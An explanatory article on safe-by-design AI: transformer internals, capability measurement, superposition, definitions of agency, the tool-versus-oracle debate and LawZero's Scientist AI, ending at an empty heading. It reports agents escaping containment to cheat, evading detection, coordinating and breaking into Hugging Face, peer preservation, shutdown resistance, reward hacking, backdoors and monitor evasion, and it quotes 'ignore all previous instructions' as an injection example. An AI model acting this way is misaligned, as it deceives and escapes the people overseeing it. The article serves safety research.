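# Safe-by-design AI architectures: can models be made less agentic or more interpretable without losing capability?

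## How today's models are built, and what designing for safety would change

A safe-by-design AI architecture is a model or system whose developers chose its structure or training objective to give it a safety property. Most developers instead train a model to perform as well as possible, then inspect it, correct its behaviour and monitor it in use. Researchers who want to start from safety have concentrated on making systems less agentic or more interpretable. A less agentic system does less to steer the world towards particular outcomes, and at the extreme it only predicts. An interpretable system has inner workings that people can understand.

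### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called the internal state at that position, and revises these lists layer by layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba Cloud, has 28 layers and a state of 3,584 numbers at each position, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026).

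Each revision is an addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $k$ as

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)$$

where $h$ is the state and $h'$ is the state once attention has made its contribution. Attention moves information between positions, so that the state at the word "it" can pick up which noun the pronoun stands for. The other component, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there; its individual units are the neurons. The weights are the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs add. They stay fixed while the model runs, whereas the states change with every input. Qwen 2.5 7B has roughly seven billion weights.

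The model turns its final state, $h$, into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. Each token $y$ has its own row of weights, $W_y$. To compute the token's logit, the model multiplies matching entries of $h$ and $W_y$ and adds up the products. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

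### From text predictor to agent

Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. The quantity it lowers is the pretraining loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

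Here $p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the token $x^i$ given the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of positions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but often bad at following instructions, so developers add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces whole outputs, each output earns a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's judgements. For tasks with a checkable result, the reward can come from the result itself. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes this for a small model learning,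 without demonstrations, to control a robot by writing Python code. In each round, the model attempts 16 task instances, eight times each. During an attempt, it repeatedly writes reasoning and code and receives text or camera images in return. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the other seven attempts at the same instance, then raises or lowers the probability of every token the model wrote, including its reasoning.

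Training that rewards a model for results reinforces whatever behaviour produced them, whether or not anyone intended it. Pretraining does not do this, because a prediction cannot change the text it is about. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding results pushes models towards outputs that steer the world. They suspect that pretraining also contributes, since a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified. How much of it current models have is a separate and harder question.

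Even after both stages, a model only maps text to probabilities. Turning it into an agent takes a scaffold, which is program code that calls the model, passes it information and carries out actions. The scaffold of a coding agent might send the model a bug report, run the command in the model's reply, append the output and call the model again until the tests pass. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, reserve "scaffold" for the part that plans and proposes actions and call the part that controls tools, permissions and network access the "harness", though "scaffold" can also refer to both. The system's agency can therefore come from the weights, the code or both. People write the code and can read and restrict it, whereas training produces the weights.

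### Measuring capability, and what a design costs

Claiming that a safer design is "as capable" as an ordinary one requires a measure of capability, and researchers comparing designs mostly use pretraining loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) explains that the difference in loss between two models is the extra information per token that the worse one needs to encode the same text. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. With a gap of 0.1 nats, the worse model gives the actual next token about 10 percent less probability, on a geometric average.

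Loss falls when a model has more weights and when it trains on more text, and both require more compute. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of the total for training is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. They calculate $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ with a formula that also counts attention and the model's extra components.

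A fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with between 14 million and 600 million weights and fitted the standard formula to their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = 1.35 + \frac{205}{N^{0.283}} + \frac{16{,}597}{D^{0.435}}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Suppose training can use $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A model with 20 million weights can then train on 30 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 3.57. A model with 100 million weights can train on 6 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 3.39. A model with 600 million weights can train on only 1 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 4.04.

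The best split of compute between model size and training data differs between designs, so simpler comparisons mislead. For example, if a safety component doubles the operations needed per token and both designs train on the same text, the safer model uses twice the compute, which a comparison of their losses alone would miss. A fair test, called an IsoFLOP comparison, gives both designs the same total compute, tries several model sizes for each, and compares the lowest loss each design reaches.

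In *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing new architectures, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also hold constant the training data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the validation text. They repeat the comparison at five budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, because an advantage at one budget can shrink or grow at the next. This trend matters for safety designs because a performance penalty is tolerable only if it doesn't widen as models grow.

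The result can also be expressed as a single number, such as the "compute multiplier" reported in *LeRoPE* (2026), which is the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to rise to match the new design's loss. The same calculation in reverse measures the capability penalty of a safer design. If the safer design needs three times the compute to reach an ordinary model's loss, the penalty is a factor of three.

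Loss is a decent but imperfect proxy for usefulness. Qin and colleagues found that improvements in loss carried over to benchmark scores. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in one training setting, and some with nearly equal loss performed differently on reasoning tasks after further training. In a few cases the model with the lower loss did worse. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning and a scaffold add later. This matters little when comparing how well readable and unreadable models predict text, but it matters a great deal for less agentic designs, because a system could match an ordinary model's loss and still be unable to finish a long task.

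### Why the inside is hard to read

Anyone with a transformer's weights can read every number it computes at every layer, but the numbers do not correspond neatly to concepts. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person, so people can rarely tell what the model is computing from the fact that a particular neuron is active.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has only two numbers for storing three colours. Red is $(1, 0)$, green is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue is $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which form three arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. The first number responds to all three colours, and an observer who sees only that number cannot tell green from blue. The colour can still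 be recovered by measuring how far the stored point lies along each arrow and discarding negative results. Pure green gives 1 along its own arrow and $-0.5$ along the other two, so it is recovered exactly.

The scheme can fail when all three colours are present at once. Dark red, which is red at one third of full strength, lands on the point $(1/3, 0)$. Salmon, which is full red plus two thirds each of green and blue, lands on the same point, so no method of reading can tell them apart. If at most two colours are ever present together, every mixture has its own point.

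Crowding several concepts into the same numbers is worthwhile because each concept is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so the sign shows which is present, and reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000. Reserving the number for one concept would mean missing the other every time it appeared, which is one input in 100. Sharing therefore produces one-fiftieth as many errors, counting two errors when the concepts cancel because both are misread.

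In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it. The networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. Large language models could benefit from doing the same. Madsen and colleagues extracted over 33,000 concepts from ordinary documents, about nine times as many as there are numbers in Qwen's state. Still, Barez and colleagues count superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several concepts even when there is room for all of them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts are stored on two separate neurons. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, although the concepts still do not overlap. Whatever the cause, reading a model neuron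 by neuron does not work. Researchers can try to separate the concepts in a finished model, or they can constrain the design so that the concepts do not mix in the first place.

### Designing for safety, and the alternatives

Two other approaches leave the architecture unchanged. Training for good behaviour, usually with RLHF, rewards outputs that raters judge harmless and helpful. It relies on raters recognising good behaviour, and on that behaviour carrying over to situations the training didn't cover. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which several standard methods together failed to remove a "backdoor", a planted bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. External monitoring checks what a system does and blocks or escalates anything that looks dangerous. Lu and Bengio want extensive monitoring, but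 warn that a capable agent might detect it and adapt.

A safe-by-design architecture changes the model that trainers and monitors have to work with. The leading proposal for making models less agentic is Scientist AI, from the non-profit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented it as non-agentic from the outset. To make models more interpretable, Madsen and colleagues insert a concept module that expresses the model's state in labelled concepts, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, fix nearly all of a transformer's weights at zero. The case for the less agentic designs rests mostly on argument, some of it mathematical, whereas the interpretable designs are supported by experiments, mostly on small and mid-sized models.

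Some researchers pursue a third aim, which is to prove formally that a system will behave safely. Dung and Mai explain that this is hard for neural networks because they are highly non-linear statistical models of complex processes such as human behaviour.

A new design can be useful alongside older protections. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always coincide, the ten are no better than one. A design that fails for different reasons than RLHF does could therefore add a lot of protection even if it is far from perfect. But developers have to be willing to use it. Dung and Mai list the "safety tax", the performance or money given up for safety, among the ways a technique can fail, because a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip the technique.

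For each of these proposals, we need to know whether developers can build the design with the property it is supposed to have, how much capability it loses or extra compute it needs, and whether it makes the system easier for people to oversee.

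## What it means for an AI system to be less agentic

An AI system is more agentic the more it selects its outputs to bring about particular outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* traces the degree of agency to three components: the actions the system can take in the world (affordances), how much it favours some outcomes over others (goal-directedness), and its knowledge and ability to reason with that knowledge (intelligence).

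A system has little agency if it lacks any one of intelligence, affordances (the means to act) or goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant and have strong wishes, yet be unable to act on them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) claims that an AI needs all three components to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Developers could limit intelligence by confining a system to one field, such as driving, but it would then no longer be general-purpose. The paper instead proposes limiting affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible. Limiting both leaves some protection if one limit turns out to be incomplete.

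### When a system has a goal

Goal-directedness is the hardest component to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but an ordinary image classifier is not, because its training objective only rewards it for reporting the probabilities that the data support. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. The classifier gets the best expected score by answering 50 percent for each. If its developers give cat pictures double weight in training, the best answer for "cat" rises to 67 percent, and the paper counts this bias as a preference.

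Defining agency as any break in the symmetry between outcomes seems too broad. A classifier biased toward cats fits that definition because it overstates the chance of a cat, but it does nothing to bring about more cats. Only an attempt to change the world, and not a slanted report, is agency in the sense that matters for losing control of an AI system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from behaviour instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming so helps an observer predict what it does. For a single choice among $n$ options, its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes down to

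$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_U(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $a$ is the option the system takes. The term $p_U(a)$ is the probability an observer would give that option after assuming that the system pursues goal $U$ with some degree of reliability and otherwise acts at random. The observer uses whichever degree of reliability fits best. The score is the improvement over blind guessing.

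A mouse can go left or right, with cheese equally likely on either side. If it always goes to the cheese, an observer who assumes it wants cheese predicts every move, while one who guesses at random gives each move a probability of one half. This mouse scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A mouse that finds the cheese three times out of four scores 0.13, and one that ignores the cheese scores zero.

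An accurate image classifier would score high on this measure for the goal of giving correct labels, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it has no goal. The two definitions therefore conflict for accurate predictors, which are the systems LawZero wants to build. The conflict is partly about words, but there is also a real problem. A predictor can be accurate because it fits its answers to the facts or because it influences events to make its answers true. Both kinds would get the same score in a test where they had no way to influence events.

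*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems with the behavioural measure above. Looking for goals inside the network isn't objective either, because researchers still have to decide which internal states count as a goal. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

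If this is right, no test score could prove that a model has no goals, but researchers could still check whether training ever rewarded the model for its effects on the world. Consequence invariance, the central safety property that Bengio and colleagues propose, rules out any such reward.

### Four ways to restrict a system

People call a system "non-agentic" when it can do very little, has no memory between queries, plans only a short way ahead, or has no goals. A system can have some of these properties without the others.

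Restricting an AI's affordances, meaning the actions available to it, does not remove any goals it has, and is harder than it looks. Even an AI in a sealed computer environment can influence the people who read its outputs. Internet access greatly extends its reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

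A model also keeps its goals when its memory is removed. A chess program that sees only the current position remembers nothing between moves, yet it pursues a win through the whole game. Its weights fix the goal, and the board records its progress. The paper argues that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal, but the weights are such a state, even when the model stores nothing about earlier queries. Removing memory does make it harder for a model to carry out a scheme that depends on remembering earlier steps, but a scaffold can restore that memory by copying old outputs into each new prompt.

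A short planning horizon limits how elaborate a plan can be, but it is weak evidence that a system is less agentic. High-frequency trading programs pursue profit with real money and very little oversight of each trade, so they have goals and affordances, even though their horizon is only fractions of a second. The absence of visible planning is even weaker evidence. Some chess programs search through thousands of possible continuations, while others use a neural network that proposes a move immediately. The network has learned to do implicitly some of what the search does explicitly, and its moves are still directed at winning.

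A system without goals could have all the other properties that people associate with agents. A weather service might store decades of observations, forecast months ahead and control its own satellites on a fixed schedule, without aiming for any particular weather.

### Tool AI and oracle AI

The hope of getting intelligence without agency is older than language models. Karnofsky (2012) expressed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment for the charity evaluator GiveWell of a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

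Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, including its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. If more data would help, the tool reports this and leaves people to collect it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because neither the calculation nor the explanation is programmed to maximise anything by influencing the user.

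Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed a similar idea, "oracle AI", in *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition limits the system's actions but leaves its goals open, so much of their paper is about how to control an oracle, and they considered even this narrow approach a considerable challenge. Karnofsky objected that discussions of oracles imagined a motivated AI trapped in a box, whereas a tool would have no motivation to contain.

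An oracle that did want something could be dangerous through its answers alone. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several ways. If it aimed to be right as often as possible, for example, it might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or use its influence to make the world simpler and easier to predict. (The essay's main argument is that agents will outperform tools.)

Like an oracle, Scientist AI only answers questions, and like a tool, it is supposed to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI "within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop preferences, rather than try to contain a fully formed superintelligence.

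A pure predictor also differs from Karnofsky's tool in how it selects its output. The tool first searches for the action that would most increase some quantity, so it selects its output for the effects that output would have if somebody acted on it, even though it leaves the acting to others. A pure predictor does no such search. It estimates how probable a statement is, regardless of whether anyone wants it to be true.

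### Goals that nobody specified

A model may have goals even if its designers did not include any. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system's descriptions of itself may not reveal implicit agency, which they attribute to imitation and reward.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) applies this account to incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

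The people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals, so a model that imitates their writing also reproduces patterns of goal-seeking. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in that text.

Reinforcement learning also makes models more agentic, according to Bengio, because it rewards correct answers, completed tasks and the approval of human raters. Pleasing raters is a vague goal, and a model can achieve it just as well through flattery or concealment as through honesty. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if it were still receiving them.

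A system that is good at completing tasks may keep itself running and gain control over its surroundings without being asked, because both help with almost any task. Philosophers and AI researchers call these instrumental goals. Bengio explains cooperation between agents in a similar way, arguing that when several agents have overlapping goals, communicating helps each of them.

Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and each fits some incidents better than others. Cheating on tasks fits the reward explanation better than the imitation one, because training that rewards high scores also reinforces any cheating that raises them. Lu and Bengio suggest imitation as a cause of "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. Reward for completing tasks is a less natural explanation for this behaviour, because it often doesn't help achieve the user's goal.

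Much of the behaviour could come from either imitation or reward. An AI that resists shutdown might be copying human characters who want to live, or it might have learned from reward that it can't finish a task after someone turns it off. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same scaffold, would help to separate the causes. If reward is the main cause, an ordinary pretrained text model is already close to being a safe predictor. If imitation contributes a lot, developers also have to change how the model learns from human writing, which is a much bigger departure from current practice.

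### Applying the definitions

A weather model is the easiest case. Developers train it on past weather, which no forecast can change, and it can only output numbers. It may be extremely capable at forecasting, but it has no preference for sun over rain. If the developers gave storms extra weight in training, the model would overstate the risk of storms, as the biased classifier overstated the chance of a cat, but it still would not try to cause storms.

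A model that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is only a predictor, but attaching it to a search creates a more agentic system. For example, a program could generate thousands of sequences, use the model to predict the shape of each, and keep those whose shapes come closest to one that would block a virus. The combined system selects its outputs for a goal, which is written in a few lines of search code, while the model's weights are unchanged. Its overall agency remains low because it knows only about proteins.

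When a pretrained text model continues a story about an employee who plots against an employer, the goals belong to the character. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* does not count a model of human text as goal-directed, and it relies on this distinction between predicting an agent and being one. The distinction is fragile for a text model, because predicting what the character would write produces that writing. If a scaffold runs the writing as commands, the results are as harmful as if the model itself had the character's goals. This would be misuse if a user had asked for a schemer, since the user specified the goal, but implicit agency if the model had slipped into a similar role while doing ordinary office work.

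A system that outputs only probabilities avoids that problem. If queried about whether the schemer would delete the company's records, it might output "80 percent", which is not a command to delete anything. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains how somebody could turn this system into an agent. A program repeatedly queries the system about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the most probable action, and includes the result in the next query. The program supplies the goal, affordances and memory, and uses the system's intelligence to choose each action.

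It makes little sense to call an AI "non-agentic" without saying whether the word refers to the model or the whole system. In the architecture Lu and Bengio describe, the scaffold works towards a goal it is given, so the whole system is an agent by design. The claim that Scientist AI lacks agency refers to the predictor inside it.

### The oracle and the dangerous plan

The most difficult case is an oracle asked how to cure cancer. It replies with a plan that includes building an autonomous AI agent to run the research. The oracle has only answered a question, but if people follow the plan, they end up with the kind of system they were trying to avoid.

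The oracle could arrive at this answer without any ill intent. If it predicts what a human expert would recommend, the expert might recommend building an AI agent. If it searches for the plan most likely to cure cancer, that plan might be to build an agent. But an oracle with goals of its own might choose the same plan because the new agent would serve those goals. Someone reading the plan would have trouble telling which of these reasons led to it.

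Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky's proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His argument bears on this case, although his example was a DNA sequence rather than a plan to build an agent. According to the AI in his example, the sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer. People ask why it would work but can't check the answer themselves. Yudkowsky argued that no AI could examine every possible plan, so the one it finds depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on what the user wanted. A user who sees only the finished plan can't know what those shortcuts left out.

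Yudkowsky objected that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, gives the AI a new quantity to maximise, namely the user's understanding. He illustrated the danger with another commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the AI on how good the outcome is, instead of on how accurate the user's beliefs are, creates a different problem, because a false statement may be the best way to get the user to do something beneficial.

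In the discussion below the post, Karnofsky suggested a procedure. A program would calculate the best course of action, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed methods that do not themselves maximise anything. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out. Yudkowsky replied that even questions about effects are hard to answer safely. In his example, there are two ways to rescue his grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. The AI must leave out most of a plan's countless consequences, and it can only choose well which ones to report if it knows what people care about.

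Karnofsky reasonably responded that ordinary software has often solved such problems. Google Maps does not reason as people do, but its route display lets them understand and check its suggestions. Yudkowsky doubted that this would carry over to much more complex systems. He cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, which made it hard to interpret.

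Yudkowsky's argument shows that leaving out the "execute" step is not enough. If people carry out plans they can't evaluate, the system is acting through them. Most people would notice if the cancer plan included an instruction to "build an autonomous agent", but they might not notice the same agent in a hundred thousand lines of laboratory software that the plan required them to install.

But the argument does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, because a person who reviews a plan can refuse it, ask for another or test part of it first. A laboratory can also test a protein without understanding how the AI found it. Yudkowsky himself said that none of the failures he described was certain.

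His examples of manipulation also depend on an AI that chooses what to say by predicting how the user will react. They apply to Karnofsky's tool if it chooses its explanations that way, but Karnofsky had specified that it should not. They apply less clearly to a system that reports how probable a statement is and was never rewarded in training for what people did with the report. With either system, it is still difficult to check a plan and to know which side effects to ask about.

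A predictor without goals could help with that difficulty. Before anyone sees the cancer plan, a program could use the predictor to estimate how likely the plan is to cause serious harm, and withhold the plan if the probability is too high. For this to work, someone has to define "serious harm" well enough to include an uncontrolled AI agent, and the predictor's answer has to be honest.

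## How the Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI is LawZero's attempt to build a predictor that would answer questions honestly. Bengio and colleagues divide the design into three stages. First, software rewrites raw text as statements that record who claimed what, a step they call contextualization. A neural network, the predictor, then learns to estimate how probable any statement is given those records. When a user asks a question, a scaffold gets the predictor's estimate, uses the same predictor to estimate how much harm the answer could cause, and then decides whether to release it.

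The February 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, had a world model that generated theories to explain the data and an inference machine that used those theories to answer questions. The 2026 version instead has a single predictor, which can answer directly or with the help of an "explainer" that proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. It also adds a formal framework, which Bengio and colleagues use to prove results about the training process.

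One example can illustrate the whole design. Rumours are spreading online that a bank is insolvent, and a user asks the system whether it is.

### Turning text into evidence

Pretraining a language model on rumours that a bank is insolvent makes their wording more probable, whether or not the bank is in trouble. Contextualization would turn each rumour into a record such as "An anonymous account posted on 3 March that the bank is insolvent". The record is true even if the rumour is false, so a model can learn from it without treating the rumour as fact.

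Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A communication act records who said what, where and when. Communication acts are the default, and they can hold sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is itself a claim about the world.

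This step is supposed to stop the model from picking up human drives through imitation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes AI models more likely to behave that way. If a robot in a novel pleads for its life, the dataset records that the novelist wrote the plea. A predictor trained on these contextualized records should still be able to estimate what the robot would say next, but it isn't trained to speak as the robot.

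The same treatment should make prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI reads, less effective. The predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as evidence that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, because an attacker could still corrupt the training data on a large scale or target the contextualization software.

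The line between factual statements and communication acts is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual statement, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements, and under the general rule a scientist's statement of a theory is a communication act. Evidently the designers can treat some well-established claims as facts. This choice has a large effect because the predictor's target treats every factual observation as certain. If a false statement is labelled a fact, the ideal Bayesian answer gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower that. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious predictions.

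The proposal lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Putting "so-and-so wrote" in front of a sentence is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether a number in a spreadsheet is a measurement or merely a claim by whoever typed it, or to find the source of a paragraph that thousands of websites have copied without attribution. The software would have to do this automatically across an enormous body of text.

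### Hidden truth variables

If the dataset mostly records who said what, a model could do well just by learning what people say. To prevent this, the design gives every claim a hidden, or latent, variable for whether the claim is true. In the example, $X$ is the claim that the bank is insolvent, and nobody has directly observed whether it is. But whenever a record contains someone asserting $X$, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the truth of $X$ as a possible explanation for the record.

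This lets the model learn about the bank from records that only mention posts. Suppose a certain account would post the rumour with probability 0.4 if the bank were insolvent and 0.2 if it were sound, and the model currently gives insolvency a probability of 0.1. It then expects the post with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.22$$

When the post appears in the dataset, training adjusts the weights to make the post more probable. It can do this by raising either the probability of $X$ or the estimate of how often this account spreads rumours about sound banks. One post is not enough to determine which adjustment is right, but the account's record on other banks and the bank's audited figures can help.

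Now suppose ten accounts post the rumour, each independently and each twice as likely to do so if it is true. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds, 1 to 9, by two for each post:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{posts})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{posts})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 2^{10} \approx 114$$

Odds of 114 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.99. But if nine of the accounts automatically copied the first, their posts add no information about whether the bank is insolvent. The odds then double only once, to 2 to 9, and the probability of insolvency rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

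Imitating the posts does not require a model to distinguish these cases. Each copy adds its own term to the pretraining loss, so ten copies push the model towards the rumour's wording about ten times as hard as one. (Developers often delete duplicates before training, but rewordings are harder to catch.) When completing "The bank is", the model will lean towards "insolvent" in both cases, which is a good prediction of what the posts say. A large language model may have learned enough about rumours to still answer sensibly when a user asks directly. The objection to imitation is that the training target never required the model to work out whether the bank was insolvent.

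Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden facts will come to dominate the model's explanations because one such fact can explain many observations. The bank's insolvency would explain the rumours, the late payments to suppliers and the sudden resignation of the finance director, whereas a theory about posting habits would leave most of that unexplained. They also assume that a hidden variable labelled "the bank is insolvent" will keep the ordinary meaning of those words. It would be a serious failure if the variable came to mean "well-informed people would say that the bank is insolvent".

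Bengio and colleagues describe ways to test both assumptions. Researchers could ask the same question in different words or another language, check that a statement and its contradiction don't both get high probabilities, and compare the answers to "$X$ is true" and "an expert said that $X$ is true". They could also read samples of the explanations the system proposes and check whether facts about the world play a central part in them.

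### What the predictor estimates

A query to the predictor has two parts, a statement $y$ and a context $x$ to take as given. The predictor, $Q$, returns a single number between 0 and 1:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. $P_n$ is the posterior, the probabilities after updating the prior on the data with Bayes' rule. The prior assigns probabilities to causal models, each in effect a computer program for how some things in the world cause others. Shorter programs start with higher probabilities, so if two explain the records equally well, the shorter one gets more weight.

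In LawZero's example, the predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but they are for the next token, not for the truth of the sentence. In principle, the predictor could predict tokens too. A program would query it for the probability that the next token of a document is "the", then "a", and so on through the vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues use this construction to argue that contextualized data lose none of the information in the original text, though they have not tested whether training would succeed.

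They call such a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and never on the effects of giving those answers. Honesty in this sense does not guarantee truth. If the bank's managers have hidden their losses well, the honest probability of insolvency might be 2 percent on the day before the collapse. More computing power would bring $Q$ closer to the posterior, but only more data could reveal the fraud.

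Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Just 300 true-or-false statements have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible combinations of answers, too many to enumerate, so a neural network has to learn an approximation. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only when $Q$ matches the posterior on every query, but they do not commit to a particular formula. The general idea is to penalise inconsistencies. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 that the bank is insolvent and 0.4 that the government would rescue it if so. The probability that the bank is insolvent and the government rescues it must then be 0.2. If the network gives 0.3, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and training can push them towards agreement even though nobody knows the correct value of any of them.

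The training process must also be consequence-invariant, so the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which version to keep may depend only on the fixed dataset. This rules out some ordinary engineering practices, such as deploying three versions of the predictor for a month and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts. A version could win that comparison by making its own forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then loses on purpose. Events that follow deployment can still be added, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later training run.

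The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail relies on those forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the loss into two parts. One part fits beliefs about how the world works to records of the past. The other trains forecasts to follow from those beliefs, with a block (a "stop-gradient") that prevents the forecasting loss from altering the beliefs. The effects of a theory's forecasts therefore cannot influence whether the model adopts that theory, for example a theory of banking. They have not yet worked out whether this construction meets the full mathematical definition of consequence invariance.

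The predictor differs from today's chatbots in two more ways. It keeps no memory between queries, so its answer depends only on the current query. LawZero also does not plan to start from a pretrained language model, a shortcut most AI projects now take, since such a model has already learned from raw text. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as an experiment, which would be a cheaper way to test whether the method improves honesty or reasoning.

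### The explainer

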